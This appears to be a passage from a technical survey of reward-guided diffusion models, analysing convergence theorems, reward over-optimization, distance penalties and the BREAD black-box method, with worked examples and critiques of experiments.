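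If the means settle, they do so at the point in the subspace that maximizes

$$f(x)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,(x-\bar\mu)^\top\bar\Sigma^{-1}(x-\bar\mu) .$$

The second term penalizes distance from the data, again measured relative to their variance. The pre-trained model thus acts as a regularizer that keeps the solution near the training data, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps it closer.

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the means converge. The reward must be concave, meaning it never curves upward, and $\lambda$ must exceed $L$, a bound on how fast the gradient changes relative to the variance of the data. After $K$ rounds, the reward at the mean is below the reward at the regularized optimum by at most about $\lambda(L/\lambda)^K d$, up to a logarithmic factor. The bound depends on the subspace dimension $d$, not the full dimension $D$. But it assumes very large batches. With $L/\lambda=1/2$,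 the batch size in the proof grows sixteenfold every round and exceeds four million samples in the fifth.

As a one-dimensional example of these rounds, let $f(x)=10-(x-3)^2$, whose maximum is 10 at $x=3$, and let the data have mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient is $6-2x$, so $L=2$. With $\lambda=4$, each new mean is a quarter of the gradient at the previous mean. The means are 0, 1.5, 0.75, 1.125 and so on, and they converge to 1, where the reward is only 6.

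### Whether guidance alone can reach the maximum

Guo and colleagues infer from Theorem 2 that guidance alone "cannot achieve the global maxima", but their proofs do not establish this. The appendix contains only upper bounds on the error of one procedure, with a fixed $\lambda$ greater than $L$, and no result showing that other choices of guidance cannot reach the global maxima.

This procedure cannot come to rest at the maximum unless the data are already centred there. At $x=3$ the gradient is zero, so the guidance vanishes and the next batch falls back to the data mean. With $\lambda=2$ in the same example, however, the first round moves the mean from 0 to 3, exactly the maximum, and the second moves it back to 0. A user who stopped after the first round would have reached the maximum with guidance alone. In this example one could also approach the maximum gradually by increasing the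 guidance strength in each round as the gradient shrinks.

The theorem is therefore best read as showing that guidance of fixed strength ends up at a compromise between a high reward and closeness to the data.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own samples

Algorithm 2 removes the compromise by also updating the model. After each round, it fine-tunes the score network on a weighted mixture of the original data and the generated samples, then uses the updated network to compute the new guidance. Fine-tuning shifts the mean of the model's distribution, so the model no longer pulls samples back to the original data mean.

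In the analysis, the mixture contains the original data and only the latest batch, with weight $w$ on the batch. Fine-tuning shifts the centre of the linear model but leaves its covariance unchanged. The next mean is

$$\mu_{k+1}=(1-w)\,\bar\mu+w\,\mu_k+\eta\,\bar\Sigma\,\nabla f(\mu_k) ,$$

where $\eta$ is the strength of the guidance. With $w$ close to 1, this is almost ordinary gradient ascent. In the one-dimensional example with $\eta=1/4$ and, for simplicity, $w=1$, the means run 0, 1.5, 2.25, 2.625 and approach 3. The first step is the same as in Algorithm 1 with $\lambda=4$, but each later step starts from where the last one ended.

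Theorem 3 shows that, for a concave reward with a finite maximum in the subspace, the gap between that maximum and the reward at the mean shrinks at a rate of about $1/K$, the usual rate for gradient methods on such problems. The theorem does not cover a linear reward, because it has no maximum.

Both convergence theorems concern the reward at the mean of the samples. For a concave reward, the average reward of the samples is never higher than this. In the example, as fine-tuning brings the mean to 3, the guidance fades and the samples regain their original variance of 1. Their average reward is then 9, while the reward at their mean is 10.

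### The simulation

Guo and colleagues tested both algorithms on 65,536 artificial data points with $d=16$ and $D=64$. They replaced the linear score with a 14.8-million-parameter U-Net, a standard network for diffusion models. The main reward was $10-(\theta^\top x-3)^2$ for a fixed random vector $\theta$. To make the task hard for the raw gradient, they chose a $\theta$ whose part outside the subspace was nine times as long as its part inside.

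For each sample, they divided the length of the component outside the subspace by the length of the component inside it. Before any steering, this ratio averaged 0.039. Raw-gradient and look-ahead guidance both used the look-ahead gap to set the strength of the push, so they differed mainly in direction. The raw gradient pushed samples much further off the subspace. Fine-tuning increased the ratio for both methods, and more for the raw gradient. The theorem that fine-tuned samples remain in the subspace therefore did not hold exactly for a real network, which had to learn from samples that were already slightly wrong.

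As the theory predicts, Algorithm 1 levelled off below the maximum reward and Algorithm 2 reached the maximum of 10. Algorithm 1 also levelled off below the maximum with a second reward based on the distance to a fixed point. Samples from Algorithm 1 mostly stayed in the region of the training data, while those from Algorithm 2 moved out of it. However, with this $\theta$, a step off the subspace can change $\theta^\top x$ nine times as much as an equal step inside it, so some of Algorithm 2's gain in reward may have come from leaving the subspace.

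The group also tested data that does not lie in a flat subspace, drawn uniformly from a ball in 64 dimensions. At equal reward, samples steered by the look-ahead guidance stayed closer to the ball than those steered by the raw gradient.

These experiments go beyond the convergence theorems, which cover only linear scores. A linear score captures only the mean and covariance of the data. If real samples form two clusters around −3 and 3, the linear model generates many samples near 0, where there are no real data. Guo and colleagues leave convergence with general scores to future work.

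### When the gradient comes from a neural network

In most applications the reward is a neural network, and its gradient can be misleading. In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) study guidance that applies an ordinary image classifier to the predicted clean image. This method works like the look-ahead guidance, but uses the classifier's loss instead of the squared gap.

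Their first result is that, under smoothness conditions, each guidance step reduces the loss by a constant factor once the noise is low enough. The factor depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of the clean sample given the noisy one. If the data lie on a subspace, this eigenvalue is zero and the result guarantees no reduction.

A low loss also does not mean that the guidance has worked. When Shen and colleagues used the classifier ResNet-50 to steer a model toward images of an indigo bird, the loss became low even in a run that failed to produce one. They attribute such failures to what the published version calls "misaligned gradients", small changes to an image that alter the classifier's output without making the image look more like the target. In another test, they applied 1,000 gradient steps to a random background, without a diffusion model. A classifier trained on noisy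 images produced recognizable traces of the target animal, but ResNet-50, trained only on clean images, did not.

Training on noise smooths a classifier. Averaging a loss of at most $C$ over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_t$ limits its slope to about $0.8\,C/\sigma_t$. A classifier trained only on clean images has no such limit. Its rougher gradient also makes each generation step less accurate, so the sampler needs more steps. Shen and colleagues reduce the roughness by averaging the gradient over random alterations of the predicted image, and reduce the number of steps needed by adapting the step size to the length of the gradient.

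Theorem 1 does not protect against misaligned gradients. The guidance it analyzes removes the part of the gradient that points off the subspace, but a change inside the subspace can also raise a classifier's output without improving the property the classifier is meant to detect.

### Guarantees without linear scores

The look-ahead loss evaluates the reward of the average clean sample, which can differ greatly from the average reward of the clean samples. For example, if a noisy sample is equally likely to become −1 or 1 and the reward is $x^2$, the average clean sample is 0, which has reward 0, but both possible clean samples have reward 1.

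Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, avoid this error. They take a positive reward $r$ and imagine a second data set in which each sample counts in proportion to its reward. If $p_t^r$ is the density of the noisy version of this data set, their guidance is

$$w\bigl[\nabla\log p_t^r(x)-\nabla\log p_t(x)\bigr]=w\,\nabla\log\mathbb{E}[r(X_0)\mid X_t=x] ,$$

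where $w$ sets the strength. At $w=1$ the model samples from the reweighted data. The guidance stays in the latent subspace if both scores are exact, because both contain the same off-subspace term and it cancels.

Their main theorem gives the exact increase in expected reward over an unguided model that starts from the same noise. Let $u$ run from 0 at pure noise to just below 1 at the end of generation. The increase is

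$$\int_0^{1-\delta}\frac{w}{u}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\rho_u(Y_u)\,\|\Delta_u(Y_u)\|^2\bigr]\,du ,$$

where $\delta$ is a small positive number, $Y_u$ is the guided sample, $\rho_u$ is the reward one would expect if generation continued without guidance, and $\Delta_u$ is the difference between the two scores. No factor is negative, so guidance never lowers the expected reward. The theorem requires neither a linear score nor a concave reward, and it holds for any data distribution with a finite average reward.

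Unlike gradient guidance, the method must train a second score network on the reweighted data. This training requires only ordinary score matching with each sample's loss multiplied by its reward, and the user can change $w$ afterwards without retraining.

The guarantee is also weaker for rewards that can be negative. Jiao and colleagues replace such a reward with its exponential, and the average exponential can rise while the average reward falls. If every sample from a model has a reward of 1, the average exponential is 2.7. If the rewards are instead 2 or −0.5 with equal probability, the average exponential rises to 4.0 while the average reward falls to 0.75. They report only small synthetic tests of reward-guided generation, in one and two dimensions.

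The same theorem partly explains the success of classifier-free guidance. Jiao and colleagues prove that strengthening this guidance lowers the average reciprocal of the probability that a classifier assigns to the requested class. The worst samples dominate this average. In their ImageNet tests, the average fell as the guidance grew stronger, though some individual samples got worse.

In *Steepest Guidance*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) extend the result to goals that depend on the whole set of samples, such as diversity. For an ordinary reward, their guidance follows the gradient of the expected reward itself, without the logarithm. They can therefore estimate it without bias from a few simulated clean samples, and they need neither a second network nor a differentiable reward. They also calculate how far guidance moves the process from the original one, using the Kullback–Leibler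 divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If $\lambda$ now denotes the guidance strength, this divergence is exactly $\lambda/2$ for each unit of reward gained.

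## What goes wrong when the target reward is set too high

Steering toward a very high reward can fail in three ways. Suppose an engineer asks for an enzyme ten times as active as any in the data. The model may generate a sequence that breaks rules all natural proteins follow, which in the theory means the sample leaves the latent subspace. It may generate a sequence that follows those rules but lies in a region with too little training data for the score network to have learned much. Or the reward model may predict high activity for a sequence whose true activity is low. These failures often occur together, because a reward model is least reliable on samples unlike those it was fitted to.

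The 2023 error bound has a term for each failure: the off-subspace loss, the diffusion error and the reward-learning error. The 2024 gradient theory leaves out reward-learning error because it assumes the true reward's gradient is available. With an exact score, the look-ahead guidance stays in the subspace, and the penalty in the regularized optimum keeps samples near the data. Guo and colleagues use "reward over-optimization" to mean raising the reward at the cost of the data's structure. The term also commonly refers to raising a learned reward while the true one stays flat or falls.

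### How the error bound grows with the target

All three parts of the bound can grow with the target $a$. Yuan and colleagues show that, given enough labels, the coverage factor in the reward-learning error is at most of order $\sqrt{a^2/\tau^2+d}$, where $\tau$ is the true reward's standard deviation. With $\tau=1$ and $d=16$, this square root is 4.1 at a target of 1, 5.7 at 4 and 32.2 at 32. At high targets it is nearly proportional to $a$, so doubling the target takes about four times as many labels to keep the bound on this error the same. The bound on the off-subspace component contains the same square root, so if the penalty for leaving the subspace is quadratic, the lost reward can grow with the square of the target.

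The diffusion error depends on the distribution-shift coefficient $S(a)$, which Yuan and colleagues work out only for the special case in which the covariance of the hidden numbers is known. There $S(a)$ is at most of order $\max(a,d)$, and the bound on the diffusion error becomes

$$a\,\max(a,d)\left(\frac{Dd^2+D^2d}{n_1}\right)^{1/6} .$$

With $d=16$, raising the target from 8 to 16 doubles this bound, and raising it from 16 to 32 quadruples the bound. Offsetting the second increase would take 4,096 times as much unlabelled data, because the bound shrinks only as $n_1^{-1/6}$.

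Because the diffusion error grows quadratically at high targets, raising the target can lower the guaranteed reward. If we ignore the other two errors and write the diffusion error as $\kappa\,a\max(a,d)$, where $a$ is the target, the average reward is at least $a-\kappa\,a\max(a,d)$. With $d=16$ and $\kappa=1/80$, this guarantee is 80% of the target up to $a=16$. It peaks at 20 when the target is 40 and falls to zero when the target is 80.

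These upper bounds don't predict the actual error. With the dimensions and sample size from the group's simulation, and all constants set to 1, the bound at a target of 8 is about 133. A model that merely imitated the data would miss the target by only 8. Reducing $\kappa$ to 1/80 would take about $2\times10^{16}$ unlabelled samples. The formula suggests that the true reward may rise and then fall as the target increases, but it doesn't show where the peak lies.

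Yuan and colleagues say the training data cover the request sufficiently when $a<d$, even though the data can contain no samples with rewards that high. With $\tau=1$, for example, a target of 8 is eight standard deviations above the average, while the highest reward among 65,536 samples is typically a little over 4. The bound stays moderate because the data are Gaussian and the reward is linear. This makes the conditional score linear in both the sample and the label, so a network of the right form that fits it at ordinary labels also fits it at extreme ones. A general neural network may behave quite differently at extreme labels.

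### The simulation

Yuan and colleagues tested their algorithm on artificial data with $d=16$ and $D=64$. They fitted the reward model to 8,192 labelled samples and trained a U-Net on 65,536 pseudo-labelled ones. They generated 2,048 samples for each target and averaged the results over five runs. The true reward was linear inside the subspace, with an off-subspace term of $5\|x_\perp\|^2$. The appendix prints this term with a plus sign, but they presumably subtracted it in the experiment, since they attribute the drop in reward partly to samples leaving the subspace.

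At low targets, the average true reward rose almost in proportion to the target, but beyond a certain point it fell as the target increased. The rewards of individual samples also became more spread out and shifted below the target. Over the same range, the samples moved further from the subspace and the distribution shift increased rapidly.

The theory would predict this shape, but the position of the peak depends partly on the penalty the experimenters chose. An off-subspace component of length 0.5 lowers the reward by 1.25 units, and one of length 2 lowers it by 20. With a coefficient smaller than 5, the fall would have begun later. The simulation also hardly tests errors in the reward model, since 8,192 labels are plenty to fit a linear reward that depends on 16 hidden numbers.

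### Tests with Stable Diffusion

The group's image experiment does test a learned reward. To get a "true" reward that they could compute for any image, they took ResNet-18, an image classifier, and replaced its last layer with a random one that outputs a single number. The resulting reward is arbitrary, though when the group looked at images with high and low scores, colourful natural scenes seemed to score higher than dull or monochrome ones. They scored the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, and added a little noise to the scores. They then trained a small network to predict the scores from noisy versions of the images.

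In their experiment, Yuan and colleagues left Stable Diffusion v1.5 unchanged and steered it with the gradient of the small network, as in classifier guidance. The algorithm in the theorems instead trains a conditional diffusion model on pseudo-labels, so the results are relevant to the trade-off that the theory describes but do not test that algorithm.

The group tested every combination of five guidance levels $1/\sigma^2$ (25, 50, 100, 200 and 400) and five targets (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16), generating 100 images for each from the prompt "A nice photo". At every guidance level, higher targets raised the predicted reward but also widened the gap between the predicted and the true reward, so the predictions overestimated the benefit of a higher target.

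Most of these targets were far above the rewards of real images. The group used a threshold of only 0.4 to pick out examples of high-reward images. Since the push is proportional to the gap between the target and the predicted reward, an unreachable target acts mainly as a second control on guidance strength. If the predicted reward starts near zero, a target of 16 at level 25 gives about the same initial push as a target of 1 at level 400.

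Part of the gap may instead arise because the small network was trained on photographs of 32 by 32 pixels but scored the very different images that Stable Diffusion produces. This mismatch exists at every target, so it does not explain why the gap grows as the target rises.

In a second test, the group kept the random noise fixed and raised the target reward from 2 to 10 at guidance level 100. Pictures of an astronaut on horseback, for example, became more colourful and then visibly worse.

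Guo and colleagues built a reward in the same way for their 2024 image test, but they gave Algorithm 1 the reward's exact gradient. They set the tuning parameter $y$ to 2, 4 and 10, and used batches of 20 images and prompts drawn from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The reward rose and levelled off within about five rounds, at a higher level for larger $y$, as expected from the regularized optimum. Meanwhile, the images changed from photographs with detailed backgrounds to increasingly abstract, stylized pictures.

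Errors in a learned reward cannot explain this change, because the experiment had no learned reward. The random-layer network does not measure realism, and the pre-trained model's influence was too weak to preserve it. Both papers illustrate the loss of quality with example images but do not measure it. Stable Diffusion v1.5 dates from 2022, so these tests are weak evidence of how readily newer image generators degrade.

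For the journal version, Li and colleagues added an experiment in offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to make a series of decisions from recorded behaviour and cannot try new actions. They present it as further support for the theory. A user who asks for a better outcome than any on record faces the same problem as the engineer who asks for an unusually active enzyme.

### Choosing a moderate target

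The simplest remedy is to lower the target. The predicted reward can keep rising after the true reward has peaked, so choosing a target requires measuring the true reward of some generated samples. For instance, an engineer could make ten proteins at each of three targets, measure the activity of all 30 in the laboratory, and keep the target with the highest measured activity. This finds a good target for the existing model but does not improve the model at high targets.

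### Penalizing distance from the data

A second remedy is to include the distance from the data in the objective. Gao, Zha and Zhou (2025), in *Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning*, treat the score as something to choose freely at each step of generation. With the forward process used above, they look for the $s$ that maximizes

$$c\,\mathbb{E}[f(\tilde X_T)]-\mathbb{E}\int_0^T\bigl\|s(\tilde X_u,u)-\nabla\log p_{T-u}(\tilde X_u)\bigr\|^2du ,$$

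where $f$ is the reward and $c$ sets its weight. The integral equals twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered process and one that uses the true score. This is similar to the penalty that Guo and colleagues derive, except that it keeps samples close to the real data and not to a pre-trained model, which may itself be inaccurate.

The true score is unknown, so Gao and colleagues estimate it during training. They average over randomly chosen training samples, giving more weight to those more likely to have produced the current noisy sample. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the network by trial and error, without needing the reward's gradient.

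They compared the method with two earlier reinforcement-learning methods that fine-tune a pre-trained model. DDPO maximizes reward alone, while DPOK adds a penalty for deviating from the pre-trained model. The data formed a two-dimensional spiral, and a sample received a reward of 1 inside a vertical band and 0 outside it. The pre-trained model had an average reward of 0.52 and a divergence of 0.17 from the data.

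DDPO raised the average reward to 1.00, but its divergence rose to 2.97. Most of this drift was unnecessary. If about 52% of the data lie in the band, discarding all other samples would give a reward of 1 with a divergence of only $\ln(1/0.52)\approx0.65$. The reward was exact, so this over-optimization did not come from reward error.

With the penalty against the data, the divergence was 0.29 at an average reward of 0.70, 0.39 at 0.80 and 0.66 at 0.90. The second increase was nearly three times the first. This resembles the accelerating growth in the 2023 bound, but it is weak evidence for that theory in particular, because the smallest possible divergence always rises at an increasing rate as the required reward increases.

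DPOK did about as well as the new method when it started from a good model. When it started from a poor one, its divergence at a reward of 0.90 was 1.21, compared with 0.64 for the new method.

Gao and colleagues also trained both methods on CIFAR-10, with the size of the compressed image file as the reward. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images. The pre-trained model's images averaged 1.10 KB when compressed and had an FID of 29.90.

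| Average file size | FID, Gao and colleagues' method | FID, DPOK |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 KB | 26.64 | 77.94 |
| 1.30 KB | 50.58 | 107.99 |
| 1.40 KB | 89.79 | 138.89 |

The new method produced better images at every reward level, but their quality still fell sharply as the reward rose. A penalty reduces the quality lost at a given reward but doesn't remove the trade-off between reward and quality.

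The image test also used a flawed estimate of the true score. To save time, Gao and colleagues used a single random training image for each estimate, and they argue that the errors average out over many rounds. But with only one image, the weights cancel, so the average estimate points toward the mean of all training images, whether or not they resemble the current sample, instead of matching the true score. The spiral test used 300 samples per estimate and is better evidence that penalizing distance from the data works.

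### Measuring rewards where the samples go

A penalty keeps samples in regions where a learned reward is more likely to be accurate, but it cannot correct the reward. New measurements can. Hu, Sonker and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization via Guidance Sampling of Diffusion Models*, introduced a method called BREAD for users who have a pre-trained diffusion model but neither a labelled data set nor the gradient of the reward. It repeats three steps:

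1. Fit a Gaussian process to all rewards measured so far. This is a statistical model that gives each sample $x$ a predicted reward $\mu_k(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k(x)$, which is usually small near measured samples and large far from them.
2. Generate one sample from the unchanged diffusion model, with guidance from the Gaussian process.
3. Measure the sample's true reward and add it to the data.

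Like look-ahead guidance, the method evaluates the reward at the predicted clean sample. A Gaussian process works poorly on raw images, so Hu and colleagues first reduce each image to 768 numbers with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text.

BREAD has two versions. Subroutine A steers toward samples that are likely, under the Gaussian process, to have a chosen target reward. Subroutine B steers toward high values of $\mu_k(x)+\lambda\sigma_k(x)$, where $\lambda$ now sets how much uncertainty raises a sample's score. With $\lambda=1$, a sample with a predicted reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores higher than one with 0.6 and 0.05.

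Favouring uncertain samples makes sense here because their rewards are measured immediately, even though these are the samples whose reward a learned model is most likely to overestimate. The new measurement either corrects an overestimate in the next fit or confirms that the method has found a better region. Without new measurements, it would be better to subtract the uncertainty from the predicted reward.

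For Subroutine A, Hu and colleagues bound the total variation distance between the generated samples and the ideal distribution for the target reward. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The bound adds up five errors:

- the difference between the Gaussian process and the true reward
- errors in the pre-trained score
- the use of finite steps in generation
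- starting from pure noise instead of fully noised data
- evaluating the reward at the average clean sample instead of averaging over possible clean samples

More labels can directly reduce only the Gaussian process's error. The theorem measures this error by its largest value over all possible samples, but BREAD labels only the samples it generates, so the theorem does not guarantee that these labels will make the bound small. The bound also contains a factor of $e^{1/(2\omega^2)}$, where $\omega$ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise and rewards lie between 0 and 1. For $\omega=0.1$ this factor is about $5\times10^{21}$, although the total variation distance cannot exceed 1. Subroutine B, which often did better in the experiments, has no such bound.

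The experiments started from 20 labelled samples and added one per round. In one image test, the reward was ImageReward, a network trained on 137,000 comparisons by experts to predict which images people prefer. For a painting of a girl who finds a giant sunflower in a hallway, an image from unguided Stable Diffusion v1.5 scored 0.31, and one guided by ImageReward's exact gradient scored 1.61. Subroutine A reached 1.29 in round 21, and Subroutine B 1.75 in round 11.

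BREAD also improved the predicted binding of drug molecules to proteins, using a docking score that has no gradient. In a simulated fusion reactor, Subroutine B kept the plasma in a desirable state as well as guidance with the exact gradient did.

These results show that a few dozen measurements can be enough for effective steering, but they do not test over-optimization. For BREAD, Hu and colleagues plot the best reward found so far, which cannot fall even if later samples get worse. The measured rewards also came from computer models, not people or laboratories. In the fusion test, a classifier decided whether the plasma was in the desired state, and it was right only 72% of the time on simulated data. New labels correct the Gaussian process toward whatever the user measures, so BREAD can over-optimize that measurement if it is a flawed substitute for the real goal.
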